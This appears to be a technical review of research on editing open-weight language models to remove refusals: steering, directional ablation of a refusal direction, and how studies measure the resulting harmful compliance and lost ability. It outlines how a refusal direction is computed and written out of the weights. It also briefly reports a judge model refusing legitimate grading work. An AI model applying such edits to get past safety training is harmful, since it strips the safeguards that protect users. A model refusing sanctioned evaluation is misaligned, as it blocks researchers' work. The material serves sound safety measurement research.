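# Harmful answers versus refusals in aligned language models whose internal representations are edited

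## Refusal, hidden representations and how they are edited

A large language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time. Companies turn such programs into chat assistants by training them further to follow instructions and to decline some of them, such as a request for advice on breaking into a house. In research on refusal, an *aligned model* is a language model with this further training. In ordinary use, aligned models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests, but they refuse far less reliably when someone with access to the model changes the numbers inside it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, largely switched refusal off in 13 openly available chat models without retraining any of them.

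A model edited to stop refusing may give a competent harmful answer, a muddled one, or a harmless one that only lacks the apology. The edit may also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. Telling these outcomes apart requires a rough understanding of how the model works and exactly what the edit does to it.

### From text to vectors to the next word

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. A vector is a list of numbers, several thousand of them in a model of ordinary size. The vectors then pass through a few dozen layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network, which processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they received, so the vector is a running total of everything the layers have added to it. The vector for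 a given token at a given layer is called a *representation*, an activation or a hidden state.

After the last layer the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, write the whole step compactly:

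P(next token | text so far) = softmax(U·x)

Here x is the last layer's representation and U is the matrix of scores. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A refusal therefore begins with the model assigning higher probability, after a harmful request, to words that open an apology than to words that open an answer.

A model's *weights* are the numbers in its matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay fixed unless someone edits them. The model's representations are numbers it computes afresh for every text, and these can be edited too.

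### What safety fine-tuning adds

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has already learned most of the facts it will ever learn, including dangerous ones. Further training turns it into an assistant. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes this training as typically a mixture of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and methods that reward it for answers people prefer. *Safety fine-tuning* is the part of this training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

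There is decent evidence that this later training leaves the knowledge intact. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the internal representations of base models and their assistant versions. To locate a fact, they ran the model on a true statement, saved one representation, and substituted it for the matching one while the model processed a false statement. If the model's verdict moved from false towards true, that location mattered for the fact. They repeated this at every layer and token position to produce a map for each model. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the maps of the base and assistant versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. The facts were simple ones about cities, numbers and translations, so the result is not direct evidence about hazardous knowledge.

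*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Removing the internal direction that controls refusal made the model less likely to refuse when it had to answer the refused questions in its own words. The probability of the correct letter stayed essentially unchanged, so the edit affected refusal without removing the knowledge.

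Refusal itself is a different story. Du and colleagues counted answers that open with a stock phrase of refusal and found that the base Llama model already declined 21% of harmful requests, against 98% for the assistant version. So safety fine-tuning does not start from nothing. But it does build something new. When they removed the base model's refusal direction from the assistant version, the refusal rate fell only to 95%; when they removed the assistant's own, it fell to 1%. (An intermediate version, with supervised fine-tuning only, still refused 79% of the time after losing its own direction. Nobody should expect one number to hold for every model.)

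Qi and colleagues found that an aligned model's predictions differ greatly from its base model's over the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and only slightly afterwards. They measured the difference at each token with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p·log(p/q), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. In a companion test, they forced base models, which have had no safety fine-tuning, to begin their answers with a refusal phrase. The share of harmful answers from base Llama-2 7B, as labelled by GPT-4, dropped from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

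These models date from 2023 and early 2024. Still, *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats the shallowness as an established property of current models, and proposes training that moves the difference into an assessment the model writes before it answers or refuses. A small edit can plausibly undo refusal, because refusal depends largely on the first few words and leaves the model's knowledge intact.

### Steering and directional ablation

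Nearly all the studies of edited models use one of two operations, and both are short enough to do by hand.

*Steering* adds a fixed vector v to a representation x while the model runs:

x′ = x + c·v

The coefficient c is the *steering strength*. A positive c pushes the model's behaviour towards what v represents, and a negative c pushes it away. Wolf and colleagues scale their vectors to length 1, so c alone determines the size of the push.

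*Directional ablation* removes a component instead. Take a vector r of length 1. The product r·x (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then sum) measures how far x extends along r, and ablation subtracts exactly that much:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

Suppose representations had only two numbers, and let r = (1,0) and x = (3,4). Then r·x = 1·3 + 0·4 = 3, and subtracting 3·(1,0) = (3,0) from x gives x′ = (0,4). If the first number stood for refusal and the second for the topic of the request, this subtraction would remove the refusal without changing the topic.

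Steering with v = (1,0) and c = −3 would also turn (3,4) into (0,4). But if the next token's representation is (1,4), the same steering overshoots to (−2,4), whereas ablation gives (0,4) again. Steering shifts every representation by the same amount, while ablation removes only the component along v that each one has. This is why steering has a strength that researchers can vary and plot, and full ablation does not.

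The toy example makes both methods look cleaner than they are, because r lies along just one of the two numbers. With r = (0.8, 0.6), ablation turns (3,4) into (−0.84, 1.12), and both numbers change. Directions in real models are slanted like this. A model may well also represent more concepts than its vectors have entries, so that concepts overlap. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey of these techniques, point out that an intervention on one concept may then disturb others. That is the basic reason to expect any edit to reduce the model's abilities somewhat, though experiments are needed to measure by how much.

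An editor can make ablation permanent by changing the weights. Every representation is a sum of what the weight matrices write into it, so removing the component along r from each of those matrices gives a model that never writes along r. Arditi and colleagues prove that this is mathematically equivalent to ablating the representations, so refusal rates measured with one method hold for the other. But as Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) note in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, an editor has to apply a change to representations on every new input and a change to weights only once. Steering with a constant vector can also be done as a weight change, because adding the vector to a layer's output is the same as altering that layer's constant term. An *edited model* is an aligned model after any of these changes.

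### How researchers find a direction

None of this is any use without a vector to add or remove. The commonest recipe is to run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the representations within each set, and subtract one average from the other:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Averaging over each set of requests tends to cancel out what the requests in that set do not share, so the difference between the two averages captures how harmful requests differ from harmless ones as a group. Arditi and colleagues computed many such differences from different places in the model. As the model's *refusal direction*, they chose the one that best suppressed refusal when removed, provided that adding it induced refusal and that removing it hardly changed the model's behaviour on harmless requests.

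The other common method subtracts one representation from the other in each pair of contrasting inputs, then takes the line along which these differences vary most (their first principal component). The two methods often agree, but they can differ. For example, the differences (2,0), (2,3) and (2,−3) have an average of (2,0), which is the part all three share. Their first principal component runs along the second number, which varies most but averages to zero. Wehner and colleagues found seven papers that compared ways of calculating a direction, and the difference of averages performed best in six of them.

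Both recipes assume that a model represents a concept as a direction. Bartoszcze and colleagues judge the evidence good for the weak form of this hypothesis, that some concepts are directions, and much weaker for the strong form, that all are. Refusal seems to fit this assumption only partly. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a cone of directions, each of which can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) extracts a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and finds typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between them, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

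It is also unclear what a refusal direction represents. It is named for its effect when added or removed, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might equally represent "harm" or "danger". Later work suggests that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), steering along either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless instructions, but the two had opposite effects on a task designed to distinguish them. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measures a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, which means they are nearly perpendicular. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, infers that a model may still represent a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed the refusal. If so, removing the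 refusal direction does not necessarily stop the model from recognising that a request is harmful, and this recognition could still affect its answer.

### The access an editor needs

Editing a model's internal representations is one of several ways to get past its refusals, and these methods differ mostly in what someone needs to use them.

A jailbreak prompt is text, sometimes an apparently meaningless string of characters, that gets an aligned model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. It requires only the ability to send text, so it threatens every model with a public interface. Harmful fine-tuning continues the model's training on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. This requires a set of such pairs and access to either the model's weights or a service through which the developer lets customers train the model. In one run that Qi and colleagues analysed, only 100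 examples and six training steps raised Llama-2 7B Chat's share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Editing uses requests to contrast and needs no harmful answers or training run. However, adding a vector to a model's internal representations requires access to them, which a customer who only exchanges text with a closed model lacks. The results on edited models therefore concern *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download and change, and tests that developers run on their own systems.

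It is debatable how much danger the method adds for open-weight models. Arditi and colleagues argue that it does not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, because people could already remove a released model's refusals by fine-tuning. They also say that it makes removing refusals slightly easier. The two claims are compatible, and the second matters more as models become more capable.

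### Three meanings of helpfulness

Papers on edited models often describe a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. "Helpfulness" refers to at least three different quantities in these papers, and much apparent disagreement comes from confusing them.

Wolf and colleagues use "helpfulness" to mean *general ability*. They define it as P(correct answer | q), the probability that the model gives the correct answer to a question q that has a definite right answer. Steering in either direction reduces helpfulness under this definition, because any large push disturbs representations the model needs for unrelated work. They also prove how this loss grows with steering strength.

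In other work, helpfulness means willingness to answer harmless requests. The corresponding failure is *over-refusal*, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. By this definition, an edit's effect on helpfulness depends largely on whether it adds or removes refusal. Steering towards refusal tends to make a model refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that its 11 distinct directions all produce much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Removing refusal should, if anything, make a model more helpful in this sense.

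The third quantity is the *quality of a harmful answer*, for which a more helpful answer is a worse outcome. It is easy to overstate, because an answer that contains no refusal may still not provide harmful help. Arditi and colleagues show an edited model that was asked to prove that the Earth is flat and, without any phrase of refusal, explained that it is round. They also show an answer that opens with a disclaimer and then supplies the harmful material. Counting refusal phrases misclassifies both answers, so they also had a second model judge whether each answer was unsafe. *Harmful compliance* means an answer that supplies the harmful content requested.

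Developers who steer a model towards safety want it to lose as little general ability as possible. When someone removes a model's refusals, however, a loss of ability limits the damage, because a model that has become worse at chemistry or code will probably also give less useful answers to harmful requests.

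## How refusals, harmful answers and lost ability are measured

A paper may report either the non-refusal rate or the harmful compliance rate as its attack success rate. Suppose an edited model receives 100 harmful requests. It refuses 10, supplies the harmful content in 65 answers, and in the other 25 drifts off topic, moralises without declining, or is too vague to help. Its non-refusal rate is 90%, and its harmful compliance rate is 65%.

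Average scores also depend on how the scale treats answers that neither refuse nor help. If 10 of a model's 100 answers are refusals, 65 help and 25 do neither, a scale that gives −1 to a refusal and +1 to every other answer yields an average of (90 − 10)/100 = 0.80. Scoring those 25 answers as 0 instead lowers the average to (65 − 10)/100 = 0.55.

Some researchers count the 25 answers as refusals instead. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a test of refusal across 44 topics, counts an answer as "fulfilment" only if it contains substantial content that helps with the request. Everything else is a refusal, including nonsense and an answer that opens with "Sure" and then offers nothing. By that rule, the model in the example refuses 35% of requests, compared with 10% if only apologies are counted.

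### The request sets

These rates all also depend on which requests the researchers chose. Most studies of edited models draw on the same few public collections. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, is a list of harmful instructions. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. HarmBench includes a classifier for judging answers, and Arditi and colleagues used 159 of its requests to compare their edit with other ways of getting past refusals. XSTest mainly measures over-refusal. It has 250 safe requests that superficially resemble dangerous ones (such as how to kill a stuck computer program) and 200 unsafe requests for contrast.

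These collections cover topics unevenly. When Xie and colleagues sorted ten older sets into their 44 topics, they found fraud, sexual content, social stereotypes and computer intrusion heavily over-represented, with self-harm less than a third as common as fraud. The wording is also uneven. AdvBench, for example, consists entirely of commands. Wording affects how often models refuse. In all eight models that Xie and colleagues tested, rephrasing requests in technical terms raised fulfilment by 8 to 19 percentage points. Turning commands into questions lowered it somewhat in six of the eight.

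Their own set has ten requests for each topic. Without any editing, GPT-4o fulfilled 30% of the requests and Llama 3 70B fulfilled 35%, partly because the topics include some that most developers allow, such as legal advice. So aligned models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests, but they refuse a smaller share when a set includes debatable ones.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), the largest recent measurement study of edited models, compared edited versions of older and newer open-weight models. "Abliteration" is the informal name for editing refusal out of a model's weights. The study used 972 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, XSTest, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and a set of malicious-code requests that Young compiled. Before editing, the ten models refused between 55.7% and 89.9% of these requests. If one of them refused 40% after editing, it could have lost anywhere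 from about 28% to 56% of its original refusals, so an edited model's refusal rate needs to be compared with the same model's rate before editing.

Another problem is that the harmful requests used to test an edit can overlap with those used to find the refusal direction, because public collections share some requests. Young found that 44 of his 972 test requests exactly or nearly matched a request in the collection that supplied the data for making the edits, and he reported results with and without those 44. Arditi and colleagues filtered their data to prevent such overlap.

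### What each judge counts

**Keyword matching**, the oldest method, searches an answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and counts any match as a refusal. It takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. Because it only detects phrases, it gets cases like the flat-Earth answer wrong, and it doesn't check whether an answer makes sense.

Keyword counts are quick to compute, so researchers use them to select edits as well as to report results. Automated editing tools try many versions of an edit and keep the one whose answers contain the fewest refusal phrases. A version can be selected because it avoids those phrases, even if it doesn't comply any more often.

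**Safety classifiers** are language models trained to label text. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, labels an answer safe or unsafe. Arditi and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 alongside their keyword count. But the "safe" label covers refusals, harmless advice and gibberish, and an answer can be unsafe without doing what the user asked.

WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, labels separately whether an answer refuses and whether it is harmful, which in principle is enough to isolate the 25 answers in the example. Young used its refusal label as his main measure. However, the same institute makes OLMo, one of the model families he tested, and OLMo's training data include about 50,000 prompts from the data set behind WildGuard. As a check, he ran a second classifier, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The increase in refusal between the two OLMo releases after editing was 32.3 points with Qwen3Guard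 and 36.9 with WildGuard, so the shared prompts do not seem to have produced the result.

The HarmBench classifier is a model that takes a request and its answer and labels whether the attack on the tested model's refusals succeeded. It comes closest of the automatic yes-or-no judges to measuring harmful compliance. It does not establish that the harmful content is correct, which takes a different kind of test. The share of attacks it labels successful can also change severalfold depending on the developer's system prompt.

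**Graded rubrics.** A vague paragraph and a complete set of instructions get the same yes-or-no label. StrongREJECT (Souly et al., 2024) includes a rubric that gives a refusal zero and grades other answers by how specific and convincing they are, though a convincing answer may still be wrong. Most of the 25 answers in the example would get low scores instead of counting as full successes or failures.

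General-purpose language models can apply such rubrics. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of safety failures in models that write out their reasoning, used two general-purpose models to rate severity from 1 to 5 under each of twenty principles. The study then used a threshold to convert the ratings into safe or unsafe labels. These labels are easier to report, but they bring back the difficulty with intermediate answers that a graded scale was meant to solve.

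Human labels are the standard against which all the other judges are checked, but they are slow to collect. SORRY-Bench had six members of its own team label 7,040 answers. People also disagree with each other, especially about partial answers, and a study can't measure that disagreement if only one person labels each answer.

### Agreement with human labels

Raw agreement is a poor guide to a judge's quality. If people call 70 of 100 answers refusals, a useless judge that says "refusal" every time will agree with them on 70. Researchers therefore usually report Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

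κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. For the useless judge both are 0.70, so κ = 0. A second judge, like the human raters, calls 70 answers refusals and 30 compliant, and it agrees with them on 90 of the 100. Chance agreement is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and κ = (0.90 − 0.58)/0.42 = 0.76. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than expected by chance.

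When nearly all answers get the same label, chance agreement is high, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for testing models on text and other media, compares WildGuard with a GPT-5.2 judge on 1,175 single exchanges. The two gave the same label to 98.3% of them, but kappa was only 0.65.

Young and others rank the judges by citing a comparison by Xie and colleagues, who collected eight answers from different models to each of 440 requests, and eight more to versions of each request that were reworded, translated or put into code. People judged that 30.4% of the answers fulfilled the request. Xie and colleagues then trained small judges on 2,640 of these labels and tested every judge on the other 4,400. Agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for WildGuard, 0.79 for GPT-4o and about 0.81 for the trained judges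 with seven or eight billion parameters.

That order is probably right, but the gaps exaggerate the difference in quality. The small judges were trained on labels from the same people who wrote the test, so they had learned its definition of refusal. A keyword list detects apologies and Llama Guard detects dangerous content, so some of their "errors" are correct detections of something other than refusal. Half of the answers responded to altered requests, including encoded ones that often produced nonsense. The human labeling rule counts nonsense as refusal, but a keyword list does not.

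Keyword matching does much better on plainer material. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, three of the authors labelled whether answers to XSTest requests were refusals. Keyword matching reached a kappa of 0.80 with their consensus, and WildGuard reached 0.93. The consensus excludes every answer on which the three disagreed, so these figures describe the easier cases. The 0.37 figure measures the reliability of keyword matching only on one mixture of answers under one definition.

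Recent studies put other judges in a similar range. *Chain of Risk* reports an average kappa of 0.74 between its model judges and three people on 80 final answers. The people reached only 0.68 among themselves, which limits how much agreement with people can show about any judge. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) compares four judges with the consensus of its human raters. Mistral 7B Instruct, a general-purpose model, came closest with a kappa of 0.94. Llama Guard 3 reached 0.90 on 97 answers, while Google's ShieldGemma classifier reached 0.74 because it missed ten answers that people considered compliant.

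| Judge | Human labels from | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | Xie and colleagues | 0.37 |
| Keyword matching | *There Is More to Refusal* | 0.80 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Xie and colleagues | 0.39 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Bosco and Srinivasan | 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Bosco and Srinivasan | 0.94 |
| HarmBench classifier | Xie and colleagues | 0.53 |
| WildGuard | Xie and colleagues | 0.61 |
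| WildGuard | *There Is More to Refusal* | 0.93 |
| WildGuard | *MUSE*, long conversations | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | Xie and colleagues | 0.79 |
| Two model judges | *Chain of Risk* | 0.74 |
| Small judges trained on human labels | Xie and colleagues | about 0.81 |

WildGuard's kappa ranges from 0.44 to 0.93 depending on the material, a wider spread than between most of the judges in SORRY-Bench. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a judge will be as reliable on a new kind of answer.

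Judges disagree most about answers that partly comply. In *MUSE*, the kappa between WildGuard and the GPT-5.2 judge on long conversations was 0.28 when only full compliance counted as harmful, and 0.53 when partial compliance counted too. *PsychoSafe* (2026), which concerns the wording of refusals in psychologically delicate situations, reports the same pattern on a different task. Its model judges agreed well with people on whether an answer refused, but less well on whether it was relevant.

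Classifiers can disagree in this way even when they flag similar shares of answers as harmful. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of models that look up documents before they answer, compares three safety classifiers on the same answers. Llama Guard flagged 14% as harmful, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%, but they often flagged different answers. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard and below 0.5 for the other two pairs.

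Finally, a model acting as judge may refuse to give a verdict. When Xie and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to reason step by step first, its safety fine-tuning led it to refuse the task when it read the harmful request. They counted each refusal as a disagreement, so kappa fell to −0.51.

### Judging edited models

This matters more after an edit, because editing changes the kind of answer the judge receives. Young had 42 edited models and their ten originals each answer the 972 requests once, and stopped each answer at 512 tokens, a few hundred words.

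WildGuard labelled 32.3% of answers from the 32 larger edited models as refusals. The HarmBench classifier labelled 75.1% of the remaining answers as harmful, so about 51% of all answers were harmful and about 17% were neither harmful nor refusals. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have given a success rate of 68%.

Most answers in that middle group are real text, since Young's automatic check for empty, repetitive or unprintable output flagged at most 0.6% of any model's answers. Some of them may hedge or miss the point, and others may be harmful answers that the classifier failed to recognise. The 512-token limit adds to this uncertainty, because 65.8% of the non-refusals across the 42 edited models reached it, so the classifier often labelled only the beginning of an answer.

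Young also tested whether keyword counts mislead people about edited models. Contrary to his prediction, they did not undercount refusals on average. Over the first 100 tokens, the length that one editing tool scores, keyword counts exceeded WildGuard's by an average of 0.5 points, a difference that chance could explain. For individual models, the two counts differed by an average of 7.0 points, sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other. Young had expected an undercount because he thought an edited model would lose the stock phrases before it stopped refusing. An unreviewed report from users of the tool had also suggested an undercount: keywords found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 requests where a model judge found more than 33.

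Searching whole answers for keywords gave a refusal rate 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's. The extra refusals were long answers that WildGuard labelled compliant but that contained a disclaimer after the opening. A researcher can therefore raise or lower a model's keyword refusal rate by choosing how much of each answer to search.

Comparing totals again understates the disagreement. Keyword matching and WildGuard gave different labels to 8% of whole answers from the unedited models and 28% of those from the edited models, and kappa fell from 0.73 to 0.39. Lopsided labels cannot explain the fall, because the edited models had a more even mix of refusals and other answers than the originals. Young notes that Cui and colleagues had found keyword counts within 5.5 points of a GPT-4 judge for each of six unedited models. Keyword matching therefore seems to be unreliable mainly on edited models.

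Young states that nobody has validated WildGuard against human labels on edited models' answers. He did no human labelling himself, and he does not claim that WildGuard was right and the keywords wrong. The SORRY-Bench figures for the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 2 and keyword matching don't fill this gap, because they come from answers by off-the-shelf chat models. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard agreed on the edited models' answers with a kappa of 0.82, but two classifiers with similar training can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with people would be.

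A few studies have human labels for answers from models under internal intervention. Bosco and Srinivasan's 300 labelled answers come from experiments on steering refusal, and they appear to include answers from steered models. If so, they give some direct support for using Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama Guard 3 to judge such models. But Llama Guard 3's kappa of 0.90 is based on only 97 of those answers, and the sample mixes several conditions. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), whose work Young cites, checked answers by hand while comparing two methods of removing refusal. They found that a model judge counted too many refusals when answers were surrounded by disclaimers. Keyword matching and WildGuard also disagree on answers of this kind.

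The most detailed human check concerns political censorship. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, had human and model judges sort 96 answers on politically sensitive topics, 64 of them from models under directional ablation. With coarse categories (made up, not made up, refused), two of the model judges were close to the human rater: Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed on 87.5% of answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 89.6%. With eight finer categories, agreement dropped to 54% for Gemini and 57% for Claude. Gemini labeled 43 answers evasive, and the human rater agreed on 14. Most of the other 29 were incomplete or generic rather than politically evasive.

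The existing checks support using model judges for the coarse question of whether an edited model refused. They give much less support to any precise figure for the answers in the middle, including Young's 17%. As a remedy, Young proposes that, for each pair of models compared, people label 100 answers on which the judges disagree and 50 on which they agree. A hundred labels would estimate an error rate near 10% to within about 6 percentage points. This would add little work, since he had already stored and scored tens of thousands of answers.

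### The case against counting refusals

Frank concludes from his data that evaluations that count refusals measure the wrong thing. He divides a model's handling of a sensitive topic into three stages. The model detects the topic, a learned policy selects how to respond (he calls this routing), and the model writes an answer. The policy can select responses other than refusal, such as a slanted account, and an evaluation that counts refusals will score the model as open when it does. A model can also detect a topic without having a policy that acts on the detection.

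Censorship in Chinese models is a good test case because the facts are known, so readers can tell when an answer distorts them. Frank first trained a simple classifier on each model's representations. It separated political questions from neutral ones perfectly in all nine models, but it did the same with food and technology, and even with randomly shuffled labels, so the perfect scores aren't evidence that the models represent political sensitivity. For a better test, he trained the classifier on five political topics and tried it on a sixth. At the best layer, its accuracy was between 93.8% and 100% in the eight models he tested this way, so the models do seem to represent political sensitivity itself.

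Yi 1.5 9B detected political content but never refused an English question about it, which fits the idea that a model can detect such content without having a policy for handling it. The ablation results also fit this idea. After the political direction was removed, three of four models gave mostly accurate or partly factual answers, so these models had the knowledge. The fourth, Qwen3 8B, stopped refusing, which would count as complete success if only refusals were measured, but it began making up facts. Across a range of ablation strengths, 39% of its answers described the wrong historical event, 20% gave the wrong date, and 1% were accurate.

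Frank reports that across three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusal of political questions in Chinese went from 6.2% to 25% to 0%, while a score for slanted framing rose from 4.33 to 4.83 to 5.00 out of 5. He concludes that slanted answers have replaced refusal as the main form of control. This is little evidence for a trend, because each percentage comes from only 16 questions, of which the models refused one, four and none. Even if two models had the same underlying refusal rate, a split of four to none would occur about one time in ten. Frank's wider survey also shows how unreliable small samples can be. One model's apparent bias against questions sensitive to the Chinese government shrank from 88 points to 9 when he increased the number of questions from 8 to 32.

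The framing score is also limited because it comes from a single judge, Gemini, which had labelled answers evasive nearly three times as often as the human rater did. Frank therefore treats the scores as a ranking and calls the trend suggestive.

These objections do not undermine the basic point that a model can exert control over a topic without refusing, because that point does not depend on Gemini. People reviewed 32 Chinese-language answers from Qwen2.5 7B and found propaganda in 94% and refusals in none. A second rater's labels matched well on propaganda (κ = 0.79) and perfectly on refusal.

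Two Qwen models appear in both Frank's and Young's studies, which allows a rough test of whether the same shift has happened with harmful requests. Between Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 4B, Frank's count of political refusals fell from one in 16 to none, while the unedited models' refusal rate on Young's harmful requests rose from 72.1% to 88.5%. These models still refuse most harmful requests, so counting refusals still measures something important. The critique applies more strongly after an edit, when most refusals are gone and researchers need to know what replaced them.

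Measuring more accurately whether a model detects harm would also have limited value. If an edited model still represents a request as harmful but answers it anyway, the user gets the harmful answer. Knowing that the model detected the harm may help someone design a defence or explain a half-hearted reply, but a researcher has to examine the answer itself to judge how dangerous it is.

### Measuring lost ability

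Researchers mostly measure general ability with the same tests that developers use to compare ordinary models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version. GSM8K contains primary-school mathematics word problems. HumanEval has 164 small programming tasks, and a program passes only if it runs correctly. These tests have definite right answers, so they avoid most of the problems with using judges.

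These benchmarks are coarse. One HumanEval task is worth 0.61 points, and Young estimates the standard error of a single benchmark score at 0.7 to 3.9 points. A loss of one or two points on one test could therefore be noise. Across his 42 edited models, the change in average score over five tests ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points.

An average can also hide a large loss on one test. One edited OLMo model lost 13.2 points on a second programming test, MBPP, although its average stayed within that range. In a separate trial of a corrected editing method, a Gemma model lost 9.7 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, and 53.0 on HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write working code. Testing only the model's knowledge would have shown moderate damage and missed the much larger loss in coding ability.

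The other approach measures how far the edited model's predictions on harmless requests have moved from the original's, without testing either model on tasks. It usually takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for the first token of the answer. This is quick to compute, and editing tools use it to limit how much an edit disturbs the model. But an answer can have hundreds of tokens, and an edit that doesn't affect the first may still affect later ones.

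Young therefore added a measure over whole answers. He took the original model's answers to 350 harmless requests and computed how probable each token was under the original and under the edited model:

divergence = average over tokens of [log p(original) − log p(edited)]

A value of 0 means that, on average, the edited model gives the original's answers the same probability as the original does. A value of 0.1 means that it gives each token about 90% of the original probability, on a geometric average, because e^−0.1 ≈ 0.90. His edited models ranged from 0.004 to 0.279, and 0.279 corresponds to about 76%.

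The whole-answer measure tracked lost ability more closely than the first-token measure. Young calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the change in average benchmark score across 56 modified models. A correlation of −1 would mean that models with greater divergence always lost more ability, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlation was −0.48 for the whole-answer measure and −0.03 for the first-token measure. The two models that lost the most ability had both met the first-token limit.

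Over-refusal has to be measured separately because neither ability tests nor divergence isolates it. Young reused the 350 harmless requests from XSTest and JailbreakBench to measure it. As expected, the rate of refusal on these requests fell significantly in 41 of the 42 edited models. In the remaining model, the edit had also failed to reduce refusal of harmful requests.

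## A mathematical model of the trade-off and its test on Llama models

Benchmarks measure how much ability a model has lost after editing. Wolf and colleagues tried to predict that loss, and the accompanying change in behaviour, from the steering strength. They first released their paper in 2024 and published a revised version at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

In the mathematical model, behaviour changes in proportion to steering strength, while ability falls with its square. Doubling the strength would double the change in behaviour and quadruple the loss of ability, so weak steering could change behaviour with little loss of ability. This would help a developer who steers a language model towards safety. It would also help someone who steers an aligned language model towards harm, because the model could stop refusing before it became much less capable.

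### Two quantities and three assumptions

Wolf and colleagues summarise a model's behaviour on a request in one number, the *behaviour expectation*:

B = P(pushed behaviour) − P(opposite behaviour)

For an aligned model pushed towards harm, the pushed behaviour is complying with a harmful request and the opposite is refusing it. B is then −1 for a model that always refuses, +1 for one that always complies, and −0.9 for one that refuses 95% of the time and complies 5% of the time. The other quantity is helpfulness, which the paper defines as the probability of a correct answer.

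Wolf and colleagues assume that steering moves the last layer's representation by a distance λc, where c is the steering strength and λ is a constant they can measure.

They also assume that for each unit the representation moves, the score of every token that belongs to a compliant answer rises by at least a margin Δ relative to that of every token that belongs to a refusal. Geometrically, the direction of the push separates the two groups of tokens by a gap of at least Δ.

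Finally, they assume that on questions unrelated to the pushed behaviour, the push acts as random noise. There is no reason to expect a direction that increases compliance with harmful requests to favour the right answer to a law question over a wrong one, so it should raise some scores and lower others at random. The noise has standard deviation σ per unit of distance. The assumption only has to hold for the few most probable tokens.

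The margin is the most demanding of these assumptions, because one misplaced token among tens of thousands breaks it. Wolf and colleagues therefore prove a softer bound that allows some tokens on the wrong side, provided the model initially gives them very little probability. This bound holds only up to a certain strength, because the push can also multiply the probability of the misplaced tokens. Suppose the misplaced tokens start with a ten-thousandth of the compliant tokens' probability, and their score rises by one point relative to the compliant tokens' score per unit of strength. Then the softer bound stays within 0.1 of the original only up to a strength of about 6.2.

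### The bound on behaviour

Suppose a model is equally likely to begin its answer with a compliant or a refusing token, so its odds of compliance are 1 to 1. Under the margin assumption, a push of strength c raises the score of every compliant token by at least Δλc relative to every refusing one. Softmax exponentiates differences in scores to give ratios of probabilities, so the push multiplies the odds of compliance by at least e^(Δλc). The logarithm of the odds therefore rises at least in proportion to c, which explains the linear effect.

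Converting odds back into B introduces the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. With B₀ for the behaviour expectation before steering, the result is

B ≥ tanh(½·Δλc + arctanh B₀)

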